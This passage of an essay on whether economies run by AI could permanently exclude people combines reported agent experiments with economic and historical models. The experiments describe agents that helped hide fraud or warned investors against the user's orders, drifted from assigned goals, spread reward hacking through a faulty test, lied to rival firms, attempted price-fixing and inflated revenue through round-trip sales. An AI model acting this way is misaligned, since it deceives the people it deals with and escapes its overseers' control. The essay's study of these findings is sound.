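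GPT-5.5 behaved even less consistently in a fraud scenario. It was working on the laptop of a company founder who wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In some runs it helped him alter the records, in some it refused, and in others it warned the investors despite his orders. Given this variation, the model does not seem to have a settled policy on fraud, and it seems even less likely to have a plan for society.

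Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would bring out such failures, so their rates don't show how often agents do these things in ordinary work or how the models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs that it might be in a test. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that today's agents never act on motives of their own. If the valley's licensing office ran on a model like these, it might occasionally bend a rule for the town, as a human clerk might, or bend one against it.

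### Keeping to an assigned goal

Most agents spend most of their time on jobs that somebody gave them, so it matters whether they keep to those jobs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. An agent might have the goal of reducing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each quarter it received news and emails pressing it to pursue profit instead, but never an order to change its goal. All four models drifted from their goals to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), about the length of a novel. The agents drifted much less when the researchers explicitly told them to ignore every other aim.

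*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when each model took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably in every version of this test. Some of the others bought the right shares with new money but never sold the wrong ones they had inherited.

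Menon and her co-workers also changed the goal from profit to low emissions partway through. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off, kept pursuing profit. This matters for human control, which Chin and colleagues say requires, among other things, the ability to reset goals. It also suggests that when the valley's bank replaces its lending system, the new one might continue the old one's policy simply because the bank's files mostly reflect that policy.

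An AI agent's drift from its assigned goal can have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and planted comments in the code that argued for the opposite. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks, but the model hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. It seems to have drifted toward more stable values that it had learned in training. However, Saebo's team tested only three models and three pairs of values, and Grok Code Fast 1 leaned the other way on privacy.

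More recent agents do even better at ordinary work. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built video games over several hours and about a thousand calls to the model, and between 96% and 100% of their work stayed on the assigned goal. Late in a build, they departed more often from their original plans, but nearly all of that work still served the game. Earlier agents were more erratic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered.

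### Habits that spread through a group

A group of agents can end up doing something nobody assigned, even when each agent keeps to its job. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this happens in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked). *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to trick the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

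When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, an agent could read a record of its teammates' programs, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating spread without any agent having to recruit another. After an automatic check approved a program that cheated, the other agents could see that such programs passed, and each then solved its own problem the same way. In one experiment, the cheater also recommended its trick in the team chat, but this made no difference. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw those programs in the record still cheated.

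Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no program carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

A group can therefore settle into a practice that its instructions forbid, that its members seldom adopt alone, and that serves no plan. Something similar could happen among the valley's banks. Suppose one bank's lending system learns that it can pass its audit by rejecting every application with a missing document instead of asking for the document. If other banks' systems can see which decisions passed, all of them might soon give the town the same refusal, although no bank had decided to refuse it.

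The habit was fragile, though. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In Critch's terms, the process was not agent-agnostic, because different agents would have produced a different outcome.

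Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and relied mainly on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. But in teams that began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round without a planted example. Vaid traced this to a single sentence explaining that programs count as accepted if they pass the tests.

Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where OpenAI agents picked up exploits from other agents, apparently through a message board. Bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, but an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore mostly have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

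### AI systems in business

Vaid's agents worked in teams, but firms in an economy mostly compete. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied competing agents in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. In their simulation, typically four agents run rival vending machines for a year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee and is told to run its business profitably. Its instructions neither encourage nor discourage lying or price-fixing.

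The researchers examined 2,583 emails between agents, from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. Most of these were false claims, but in one email Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to join a scheme to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. All 20 runs contained misaligned emails. An agent's odds of sending one were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. More successful models were no more or less likely to send them.

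Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causation. But the agents' deception looks more like a response to circumstances than a settled aim. Their steady aim was profit, and lying was one way they pursued it when business was bad.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated something closer to the valley's economy. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. They negotiate, sign deals, pay invoices and can go bankrupt, and each tries to maximise its own net income. The researchers had eight models take turns running one of the roasters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned about $15,900 on average and GPT-6 Astra about $14,400. Three of the eight models earned less than a simple fixed-rule program, which made about $3,200.

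In another experiment, the researchers gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that the two sell each other goods at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

This is a small version of Scott Alexander's closed loop between a steel firm and a robot firm, which he thought could arise only by accident. The two agents agreed to such a loop within weeks of simulated time because it met a target. But people had set that target and could have withdrawn it. The loop also needed the rival's cooperation, so it failed whenever the rival was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

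### From simulated firms to an economy

An order might lack a controlling goal in several ways, and today's evidence best fits the one in which AI systems have only local tasks. Current agents can keep to a narrow job for hours, and when they pursue something else, it is usually because of the particular situation. The models of 2024 and 2025 were better described as having unstable goals. This evidence doesn't establish that an AI system capable of running a central bank would have no wider aims. Tests can reveal a motive only if they happen to trigger it, so a system that passes them may still have motives they didn't trigger.

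An economy might also contain fewer independent systems than it appears to. If the licensing office, the bank and the canal scheduler all ran on copies of one model, a disposition like the one in the labelling experiment could push all their decisions the same way, even if they never communicated. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes similar preferences among models, which suggests that this could happen to some extent even with models from different companies. Such an economy would have something like a goal, even without a ruler in the usual sense.

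The experiments also cover far less time than the exclusion they might help explain. The simulated markets ran for a year at most, with the same models throughout, and the investment-fund tests covered several simulated years in only a few dozen rounds. In a real economy, AI systems would be retrained and replaced many times, and competition might make them more consistent or less. The simulated markets also include customers but no citizens, so they can't show anyone losing influence or trying to regain it.

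These studies do show that the character of individual systems is a poor guide to the character of the group. The market in *CoffeeBench* had no aim, although each firm in it had a clear one. Even though Vaid's agents had no common aim, most of them cheated once the record contained an accepted cheat. Such a habit can be hard to correct even when nothing is defending it. After an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20% of the agents went on to cheat if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

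## What would keep people out if nothing was trying to?

Cheating persisted among Vaid's agents although no one defended it, because each newcomer found the same record and drew the same conclusion. Exclusion could persist similarly if ordinary features of an economy kept undoing whatever brought people back. Four features that might do this are competition between firms, unequal growth of wealth, the difficulty of changing course alone, and growing dependence on machines. Each would stop keeping people out under some condition, which simple arithmetic helps to find. Nobody has measured the rates involved, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

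### Competition between firms

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies to AI the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and variants must spread at different rates. Firms could meet all three. Some consult people before large decisions and others don't, new branches and imitators copy a firm's way of working, and faster firms take a growing share of the market. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that the most successful AI systems will be those able to deceive people and seek power, but selection could exclude people even without such systems if waiting for people slows a firm down.

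Suppose that firms which keep people in their decisions grow more slowly than the others by *c* per year. Suppose also that each year a fraction *m* of the machine-run firms, measured by size, readmits people, perhaps because an important customer insists on it. If *h* is the human-run share of the economy, then

yearly change in *h* = *m*(1 − *h*) − *ch*(1 − *h*).

The first term is the share of firms that readmit people, and the second is the share that human-run firms lose to faster rivals. The two cancel when *h* = *m*/*c*. If consulting people slows a firm's growth by ten percentage points a year (*c* = 0.10) and one machine-run firm in a thousand readmits people each year (*m* = 0.001), the human-run share settles at 1%. Starting from 90%, it would fall to 10% in about 45 years.

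Biologists use the same formula for harmful mutations, which keep appearing as selection removes them. According to the reference site Bionity, their frequency in the simplest case is the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage the mutation causes. Harmful mutations therefore stay rare but never quite vanish, and human-run firms would do the same. This would help the town in the valley little unless its own bank were one of those firms.

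The result depends entirely on the ratio of *m* to *c*. If consulting people lowered a firm's annual growth by only 0.2 points, human-run firms would hold half the economy, and if it lowered growth by 0.1 points or less, they would eventually hold all of it. If consulting people is as small a burden as Christiano thinks looking after them is, competition would do little to keep them out. Critch's story of the cancelled check-ins suggests a larger burden.

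Consulting people puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't bear the same cost, so a law that made every firm consult people would remove the disadvantage wherever it applied. Exclusion still would not end quickly, because firms would no longer lose by readmitting people but would have no new reason to do it. If *c* fell to zero and *m* stayed at one in a thousand, the human-run share would take almost 700 years to climb from 1% to 50%.

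Selection also needs rivals. Pierson (2000), a political scientist, points out in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political institutions rarely face competitors ready to take their "customers" when they perform badly, though he allows exceptions such as elections and relations between states. So competition might push people out of the valley's bank but not out of the river authority. However, the authority also wouldn't lose out to a rival for ignoring them.

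### A shrinking share of wealth

People could also lose influence without any firm changing how it works. Some assets are directed by people and others by AI systems, regardless of who legally owns them. The AI-directed assets might grow faster because AI systems invest better, or because they reinvest all their returns while people spend part of theirs on living. If *d* is the yearly gap between the two growth rates and *s* is the human-directed share of all assets, then the ratio of human-directed to AI-directed assets, *s*/(1 − *s*), is multiplied by e<sup>−*dt*</sup> over *t* years.

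A share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With a gap of five percentage points, the odds after 100 years are 9 × e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.06, which is a share of about 6%. The decline is easy to overlook at first because people still direct 42% of all assets after 50 years, but after 200 years they direct 0.04%.

This could happen without anyone becoming poorer. If human-directed assets grew at 2% a year and machine-directed ones at 7%, people would direct more than seven times as much wealth after a century, but a shrinking share of the total. Kulveit and colleagues describe this relative disempowerment and suspect that almost all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure. The town could offer more for water every year and still be outbid, because the maximum price the factories' purchasing system would pay would rise faster.

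Here too, the size of the gap matters more than whether there is one. Christiano's investor saves slightly less than everyone else, so in an economy that grows at 7% a year, the investor's wealth would grow only about 0.3 percentage points slower than other people's. At that rate, a 90% share of wealth would take roughly 1,700 years to fall to 6%.

A tax could stop the decline without closing the gap. If a government moves a fraction *x* of machine-directed assets into human hands each year, the human-directed share settles at *x*/*d*, by the same arithmetic as for the firms. With a gap of five points, a tax of 1% a year would hold the share at 20%, and a tax of 2.5% would hold it at 50%. But the tax would have to continue for as long as the gap did, and somebody would need the power to collect it. The calculation also assumes that people keep the property they legally own.

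### Waiting for everyone else

An office might prefer to have people back and still lose by readmitting them first. Suppose that the river authority and the bank can each consult people or decide without them. Consulting takes a week, while AI systems settle matters with one another in seconds. If only one of the two consults, it holds up the other and misses opportunities. If both do, they wait for the same week, and their decisions provoke fewer disputes. The payoffs might look like this, with the authority's first:

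| | Bank consults people | Bank decides without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority consults people** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Authority decides without them** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

This game has two *equilibria*, states that no participant gains by leaving on its own. In one, neither authority consults, and an authority that starts consulting alone drops from 3 to 1. In the other, both consult, and an authority that stops drops from 4 to 3. Both are better off in the second state, but neither can move them there from the first by itself.

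When there are many offices and a fraction *p* of an office's partners consult people, the office earns 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average if it also consults people, and 3 if it doesn't. It therefore does better by consulting people once more than two-thirds of its partners do. If a law got slightly more than two-thirds of the offices to consult people, it could later lapse and the rest would still follow.

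Sweden made a change of this kind when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, but about 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum opposed switching. Parliament approved the change in 1963, and the whole country switched on one September morning in 1967. No driver could have started this alone, but once everyone had switched, there was no reason to go back. A treaty could similarly let countries slow down together when each feared being the first.

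*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, describes how British railways went on using small, antiquated coal wagons well into the twentieth century. The researcher Scott estimated that larger wagons, under the railways' control, would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and regulations required it either to carry them or to compensate their owners, many of which were coal mines. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Another researcher, Van Vleck, defended them as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited. On Scott's account, nobody had planned this wasteful arrangement, but it outlived its original purpose by decades and ended soon after nationalisation.

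This all assumes that an office has no reason to stop consulting people once the others consult them. Suppose instead that the payoff for deciding without people while the other office consults them were 5, not 3. Each office would then do better without people whatever the other did, and the only stable state would be the one in which neither consults them. Critch's boards seem to be in this position, since each gains by cancelling its check-ins even if its rivals keep theirs. A treaty among those boards to keep the check-ins would need enforcement for as long as it lasted, whereas Swedish drivers need little policing to stay on the right.

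### Dependence that deepens with time

In the first year of automation, the town could probably still have run the canals itself. Forty years later, it might have neither the equipment nor anyone who knew how. Pierson uses the term *path dependence* for processes like this, in which each step in one direction makes another more likely because it becomes harder to turn back.

He illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it together with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw moves one colour's share from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a draw changes that share by less than a percentage point. The mixture settles at a level that depends mostly on the luck of the early draws.

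Pierson draws on the economist W. Brian Arthur, who identified four things that make a technology more attractive as more people use it: large set-up costs, skills that improve with practice, the benefit of matching what others use, and the expectation that it will win. All four could favour machines in the valley. The authority has already paid for automatic gates, its software has improved with use, the bank's systems are compatible with that software, and everyone expects automation to continue.

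In one of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and technique B is worth only 4. Each adoption of A raises its value to later users by 0.1, and each adoption of B raises its value by 0.3. Every newcomer chooses A, because B never gets its first user. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it. If human-run institutions resembled B, a society could abandon them early for good reasons and end up worse off than if it had kept them.

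The economist David (1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typewriters, typists and typing schools formed a system that was "nobody's design", and the separate decisions of thousands of buyers and learners kept it in place. Manufacturers could cheaply rearrange the keys, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers adapted the machines to typists' habits.

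In the valley, the adaptation would run the other way. Engineers might build canal gates without handles or walkways, and keep records in formats that only software can read. Replacing the equipment one piece at a time wouldn't help, because each new part would have to fit the old ones. Puffert gives this as one reason more than half of the world's railway routes still use a track width that comes from horse-drawn coal carts, even though none of the original equipment is still in use.

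The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with something clearly worse. If technique B has an owner who sees its promise, the owner can sell it at a loss until it catches on and recover the money later. They also found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was poor, and cited studies that put its advantage over QWERTY at 2% to 6% at most, though an ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted puts it at about 10%. QWERTY may therefore have survived partly because replacing it wasn't worth the trouble. According to the web page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, staying with an old technology is an equilibrium unless the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching.

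Pierson replies that Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy hardly applies to institutions, since nobody can patent a better way of governing and collect the profits. Political results are also harder to measure than profits, politicians seldom plan far ahead, and the rules of most political institutions favour the status quo. His reply is convincing for the river authority but less so for the bank, which a rival could undercut. AI systems might also plan further ahead than politicians, but that would help the town only if someone had given one of them the job of considering whether people should run the canals again.

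### Work that people can no longer check

Someone who wants to overrule a machine has to be able to tell when it is wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation gradually destroys this ability, because people acquire it by doing the routine work that machines take over first. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version of their model, the stock of human expertise *S* changes according to

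yearly change in *S* = practice − *kS*,

where *k* is the rate at which skills fade. Expertise settles at practice/*k*, and if practice stops, it decays by the factor e<sup>−*kt*</sup>. The cost of checking a piece of work is

(wage × time until the results show) / *S*.

Halving expertise therefore doubles the cost, and people stop checking when the cost exceeds what anyone will pay.

Suppose that a human audit of the canal schedule costs $20,000, that the authority will pay up to $50,000, and that skills fade at 5% a year. If all practice stopped, the audit would become too expensive after about 18 years, even though nobody had decided to abolish human oversight. The town could keep the audit affordable indefinitely by maintaining just over 40% of the former practice, but someone would have to pay for that practice once the jobs that used to provide it were gone.

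Experts who remain may speed up their own replacement. Each correction they make to an AI system creates a record that can help train its successor, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Another AI system is the obvious substitute for human checking and is far cheaper, but if the two systems learned from similar data, the checker is likely to miss the first one's mistakes.

This could lead to what Catalini and colleagues call a *Hollow Economy*, in which measured output soars but people control less of it and get less of what they wanted. A tutoring program, for example, might earn excellent satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. To estimate the waste, the researchers multiply the share of AI work that people can't verify by how far the AI systems have drifted from human intentions. If people can't verify 40% of the work and the drift is 0.1 on a scale from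 0 to 1, then 4% of all AI labour goes into output that passes its tests but doesn't do what people intended. Firms tolerate this because others bear much of the damage.

There is still little evidence for this process. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost the ability to check a machine's work. Catalini and colleagues also disagree with Restrepo about whether the economy would lose much without human workers, because they think human checking becomes the scarce resource that limits useful output. If they are right, skilled checkers might keep considerable bargaining power, unless firms find it cheaper to skip the checks.

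Several measures could prevent the decline. Strict liability for damage would give firms a reason to spend more on checking. Simulators could replace some of the lost practice, though Catalini and colleagues concede that machines can also take over any task a simulator reproduces perfectly. Better monitoring tools could reveal mistakes sooner. Some work, including many mathematical proofs, also stays easy to check even when it is hard to do.

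Dependence would reinforce the pressure from competition, since fewer firms could readmit people if hardly anyone knew the work. If *m* fell tenfold in the earlier example, the human-run share would settle at 0.1% instead of 1%. But dependence could also cause the AI-run order it supports to collapse. Catalini and colleagues expect hidden faults to build up in a Hollow Economy until an unusual event makes many systems fail at once. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms briefly left the American stock market short of buyers and sellers. Such a failure could destroy the river authority, but people would still not know how to run the canals.

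### Many ways to be excluded

AI economies and institutions with no controlling goal would have nothing aiming to keep their arrangements the same, so some later arrangement might seem bound to let people back in.

The reply is that any arrangement that gives people no say excludes them, and a great many possible arrangements do that. An AI order that changed at random would therefore probably end up in another arrangement that excludes people. A railway's track width survives because every new part has to match the old ones, but exclusion could survive even if every part of the order changed, as long as none of the changes happened to give people a say.

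In the valley, the town gets its water only if the licensing office, the bank and the canal scheduler all answer to it at the same time. Suppose all three change at random every ten years, and each has an even chance of answering to the town. Seven of the eight equally likely combinations leave the town without water. No arrangement is designed to last more than ten years, but the town waits 80 years on average for one in which all three answer to it.

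Eighty years is long but not permanent. At these odds, the town would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of staying excluded for 1,000 years. Once people regained influence, they would want to keep it and could use it to make the next change less random. Target size alone can explain why exclusion might outlast the arrangements that produce it, but without some further barrier, drift would sometimes bring people back.

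The four mechanisms could keep people out. If competition cut each office's chance of answering to the town in a given decade from one half to 1% (the human-run share in the first example), all three would answer to it together in only one decade out of a million. The average wait would be ten million years.

That figure assumes that the three offices change independently. If a single reform could change all three, the 1% would apply only once and the average wait would be 1,000 years. The figure also assumes that people need all three changes to happen at once. Suppose instead that they have ten separate routes back, such as a court ruling, an election or a strike by the last indispensable engineers, and need only one. If each has a 1% chance of opening in a given decade, the average wait for at least one to open would be about a century.

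The barriers would also have to last, and an order with no controlling goal has no general tendency to preserve them. The gap in speed between people and machines might persist for as long as both exist, so consulting people would still put firms at a disadvantage wherever they compete on speed. The growth gap, the skills shortage and the incompatible canal gates depend on circumstances that could change within a few decades. Holding the chance of return at 1% for ten million years means assuming that none of these circumstances changes in that time.

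## How long do institutions last when no one fully controls them?

Exclusion would count as permanent only if the barriers around the valley's economy held for centuries, and no one has yet observed an AI-run economy for even a year. The closest evidence comes from companies, states and government offices, which no one fully controls either, and many of which have lifespans that researchers have measured. These lifespans are only part of the answer, because exclusion can outlast any one arrangement, just as companies in general continue when one of them closes.

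### Companies die and other companies replace them

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined whether a company's risk of death depends on its age, using data on 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Earlier researchers had defended almost every possible view about how age affects that risk. Young firms might be fragile because they lack experience, or safe for a while because they still have their founders' money. Old firms might become less adaptable as their rules accumulate.

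Thousands of the companies were still alive in 2009, so nobody knows their full lifespans. Using only companies that were born and died within the period, the researchers estimated a half-life of about 7 years, the time it takes for half of any group to die. But this leaves out the companies that lasted longest. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial, includes each surviving company by counting it as having lasted at least as long as it has been observed. This raised the estimate to between 10.5 and 11.9 years, and Daepp and colleagues settled on about a decade as typical. The risk of death was roughly the same in every industry and at every age, though slightly lower in the first few years.

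"Death" is too strong a word for most of these events. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the total, and bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. If the valley's bank merged with a rival, its loans, its software and perhaps its rule about waterworks would pass to the new owner.

Daepp and colleagues also extended their result over centuries. If companies everywhere faced a constant risk of dying of about 10% a year, which corresponds to the 7-year half-life, then of 100 million companies, 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, lasted until 2006. With a half-life of ten years, almost 100,000 of the companies would reach 100 and about 95 would reach 200, but none would come near Kongo Gumi's age. A small change in the yearly risk makes a large difference over two centuries, which is a good reason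 to distrust claims of permanence extrapolated from a short record.

The company as a legal form has lasted much longer than most individual companies. Britain began letting people create companies by simple registration in 1844 and gave shareholders limited liability in 1855. If the companies of 1855 had disappeared at the modern rate, about one in 140,000 would be left, but the form has spread to nearly every country. Nobody had to rescue the form when a company failed, because the law, the accountants and the investors were still there, and whoever wanted the failed company's customers usually registered another company.

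If an arrangement lasts *L* years on average, and each successor has a probability *q* of readmitting people, then exclusion lasts *L*/*q* years on average. For example, arrangements with a half-life of ten years last about 14 years on average. If one successor in fifty readmitted people, exclusion would last about 720 years on average, although only about one arrangement in a thousand would reach its hundredth year. Company records help to estimate *L* but not *q*.

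An entire kind of institution can also end. The German sociologist Max Weber's *Bureaucracy* describes how the Papal States, France and England sold public offices, with army commissions still on sale well into the nineteenth century. Britain stopped selling commissions in 1871. Until then, the practice had continued as individual officers retired or died, because each left a place for another buyer. It ended because a government had authority over every commission and decided to abolish the sale.

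### Do states weaken with age?

Marten Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis on 324 premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off (summarized in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis*, Santa Fe Institute, 2023). A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stops rising, a few lasted far longer than the rest.

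Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the states date from between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The team found a similar pattern in a second database of 291 political units, and in the first database after removing dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because ruling families quarrel over succession. An earlier study of 42 empires had found a constant risk, like the one for companies. Kemp suggests that states might weaken because of growing inequality, damage to the land and conflict within the elite, among other reasons, but he leaves it to later research to determine which of them matter.

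It is hard to say when a state has ended. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an "end" can mean the collapse of a whole society, Rome's change from a republic to an empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the throne. Historians also disagree about dates. The Byzantine Empire might have ended when crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204 or when the city fell in 1453, so the researchers used both early and late estimates. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, also offers a stricter version that counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years.

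These problems make the curve less certain. They also matter for exclusion, because a coup may end a state in Kemp's data and leave most of its subjects as powerless as before. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and 1912. According to Chi Xu, another member of Scheffer's team, dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years. Rule by emperors, with interruptions, lasted about seven times as long. Some founders of dynasties came from the bottom of society. The first Ming emperor, who took the throne in 1368, was born to poor peasants, but he too governed as an emperor. The dynasties fell without giving the farming majority a lasting say in government.

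This is probably the best historical evidence that exclusion can last a very long time while the arrangements behind it are replaced. It is much weaker evidence about an order with no controlling goal, because emperors wanted to keep their power and paid officials and soldiers to protect it.

### How an economy can survive a change of government

After the American Civil War, the South had to free its slaves and let Black men vote, but its economy changed much less. It kept its large plantations and its poorly paid, uneducated workforce, and it remained relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a model to explain how this could happen.

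They distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from laws such as the right to vote, from *de facto* power, which comes from money, weapons or organisation. In each period, a small elite competes with a large body of citizens. Whoever has more power in total chooses the economic rules for that period and the political regime for the next one. Leaving out terms that don't matter here,

elite's power = *φ* × (what its members spend on politics),

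citizens' power = *ω* + *η*.

Here *φ* is how much power a dollar buys, *ω* is how well citizens happen to organise in that period, and *η* is the advantage democracy gives them, which is zero in a dictatorship. Citizens could spend money too, but each has too little at stake to do so.

Suppose that 1,000 workers each produce $100 worth of goods, and that ten landowners can force wages down. Forcing wages down wastes a tenth of the output and leaves the workers with 60% of the rest. Each worker's wage falls from $100 to $54, a loss of $46, while each landowner gains $3,600. The landowners will probably be the ones who pay for a politician, because each has far more at stake than any one worker.

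If the country then becomes a democracy, the citizens gain 10 units of power. The landowners respond by buying 10 more units of their own, through bribes, control of parties or violence. They stop at exactly 10 because they spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, and that point depends only on the gap between the two sides' power. If a dollar buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, the landowners are as likely to set wages after the reform as before it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this *invariance*. In the South, planters and their allies used violence, barriers to voting and limits on workers' freedom to move, and almost a century passed before more effective reforms.

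In the model, persistence can end if democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage. The elite can then no longer profit from fighting democracy, and it may become permanent. Smaller advantages can backfire, because they give the elite more reason to spend money on fighting it. Reforms also work better in combination. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament, and accompanying reforms abolished old trading monopolies, so the people who might have reversed the political change lost some of the income they would have used to do so.

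In this model, an institution persists only if somebody values it enough to pay for it. The landowners who pay don't need a common plan, since each one spends for his own benefit. In the valley, a purchasing system whose job is to keep water cheap might do the same if its owners let it hire lobbyists. It would have more reason to hire them if a new law gave the town a vote on water and that vote threatened to raise the price. Systems with narrow tasks could therefore be enough to cancel the reform, even if none of them had the goal of keeping the town out. A rule that stopped AI systems from spending money on politics would remove this particular mechanism, although the rule would itself need enforcement.

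Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that other cases work differently. After independence in much of Africa, and at times in Bolivia and Mexico, new elites replaced the old ones and adopted their worst practices, and much of what they controlled stayed the same.

### Offices that work for anyone

New rulers often inherit an administration. Weber, who died in 1920, calls a fully established bureaucracy one of the social structures that are "the hardest to destroy" (*Economy and Society*, 1978 English edition). He argues that officials share an interest in keeping the organisation going and that none of them can stop it alone. The public can't easily replace them, because the work requires training and close coordination, and chaos follows when it stops. He adds that officials are loyal to the office rather than to a person, so the bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it.

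Weber writes that an occupying army only has to change the top officials to keep a country's administration running. Otto von Bismarck spent years as German chancellor making his ministers dependent on him and was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. France changed rulers repeatedly after Napoleon's empire but kept essentially the same administration.

Weber thought this durability came less from written files than from the habit of obedience. He considered it naive of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin's followers to hope that destroying public documents would end domination, since officials and citizens would keep following the rules they were used to. An AI-run office might depend more on its files. Menon and her co-workers found that new models often continued a policy inherited from an older one, and an AI system that replaces another may know its predecessor's habits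 mainly from the records. Losing the files could therefore do more damage to the valley's river authority than to an office full of experienced clerks.

Some readers also credit Weber with the idea that an office outlives its purpose. The version of his text in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) says that an office tends to continue after "having fulfilled its task". In the 1978 edition, the same sentence is only about filling vacancies, so a translator may have introduced the idea.

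Weber's evidence fits the claim that conquest and revolution often replace the leaders of an administration without replacing the administration, but his conclusion that a complete bureaucracy is "practically indestructible" goes too far. His examples include the officials of ancient Egypt and the later Roman Empire, and neither administration exists today. He also notes that a bureaucracy needs a continuous income, which for a state usually means taxes, and that permanent agencies have been the exception in history.

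An apparatus that works for anyone would also work for people who have lost control of it, if they could get back in charge. But in the valley there may be no position that gives anyone that control, since even the river authority's commissioner can't change an allocation by refusing to sign it.

### Two automated systems that harmed people for years

Institutions have already used software to make decisions that hurt large numbers of people. Two cases, one in Australia and one in Britain, show how long such systems can run while people are still in charge.

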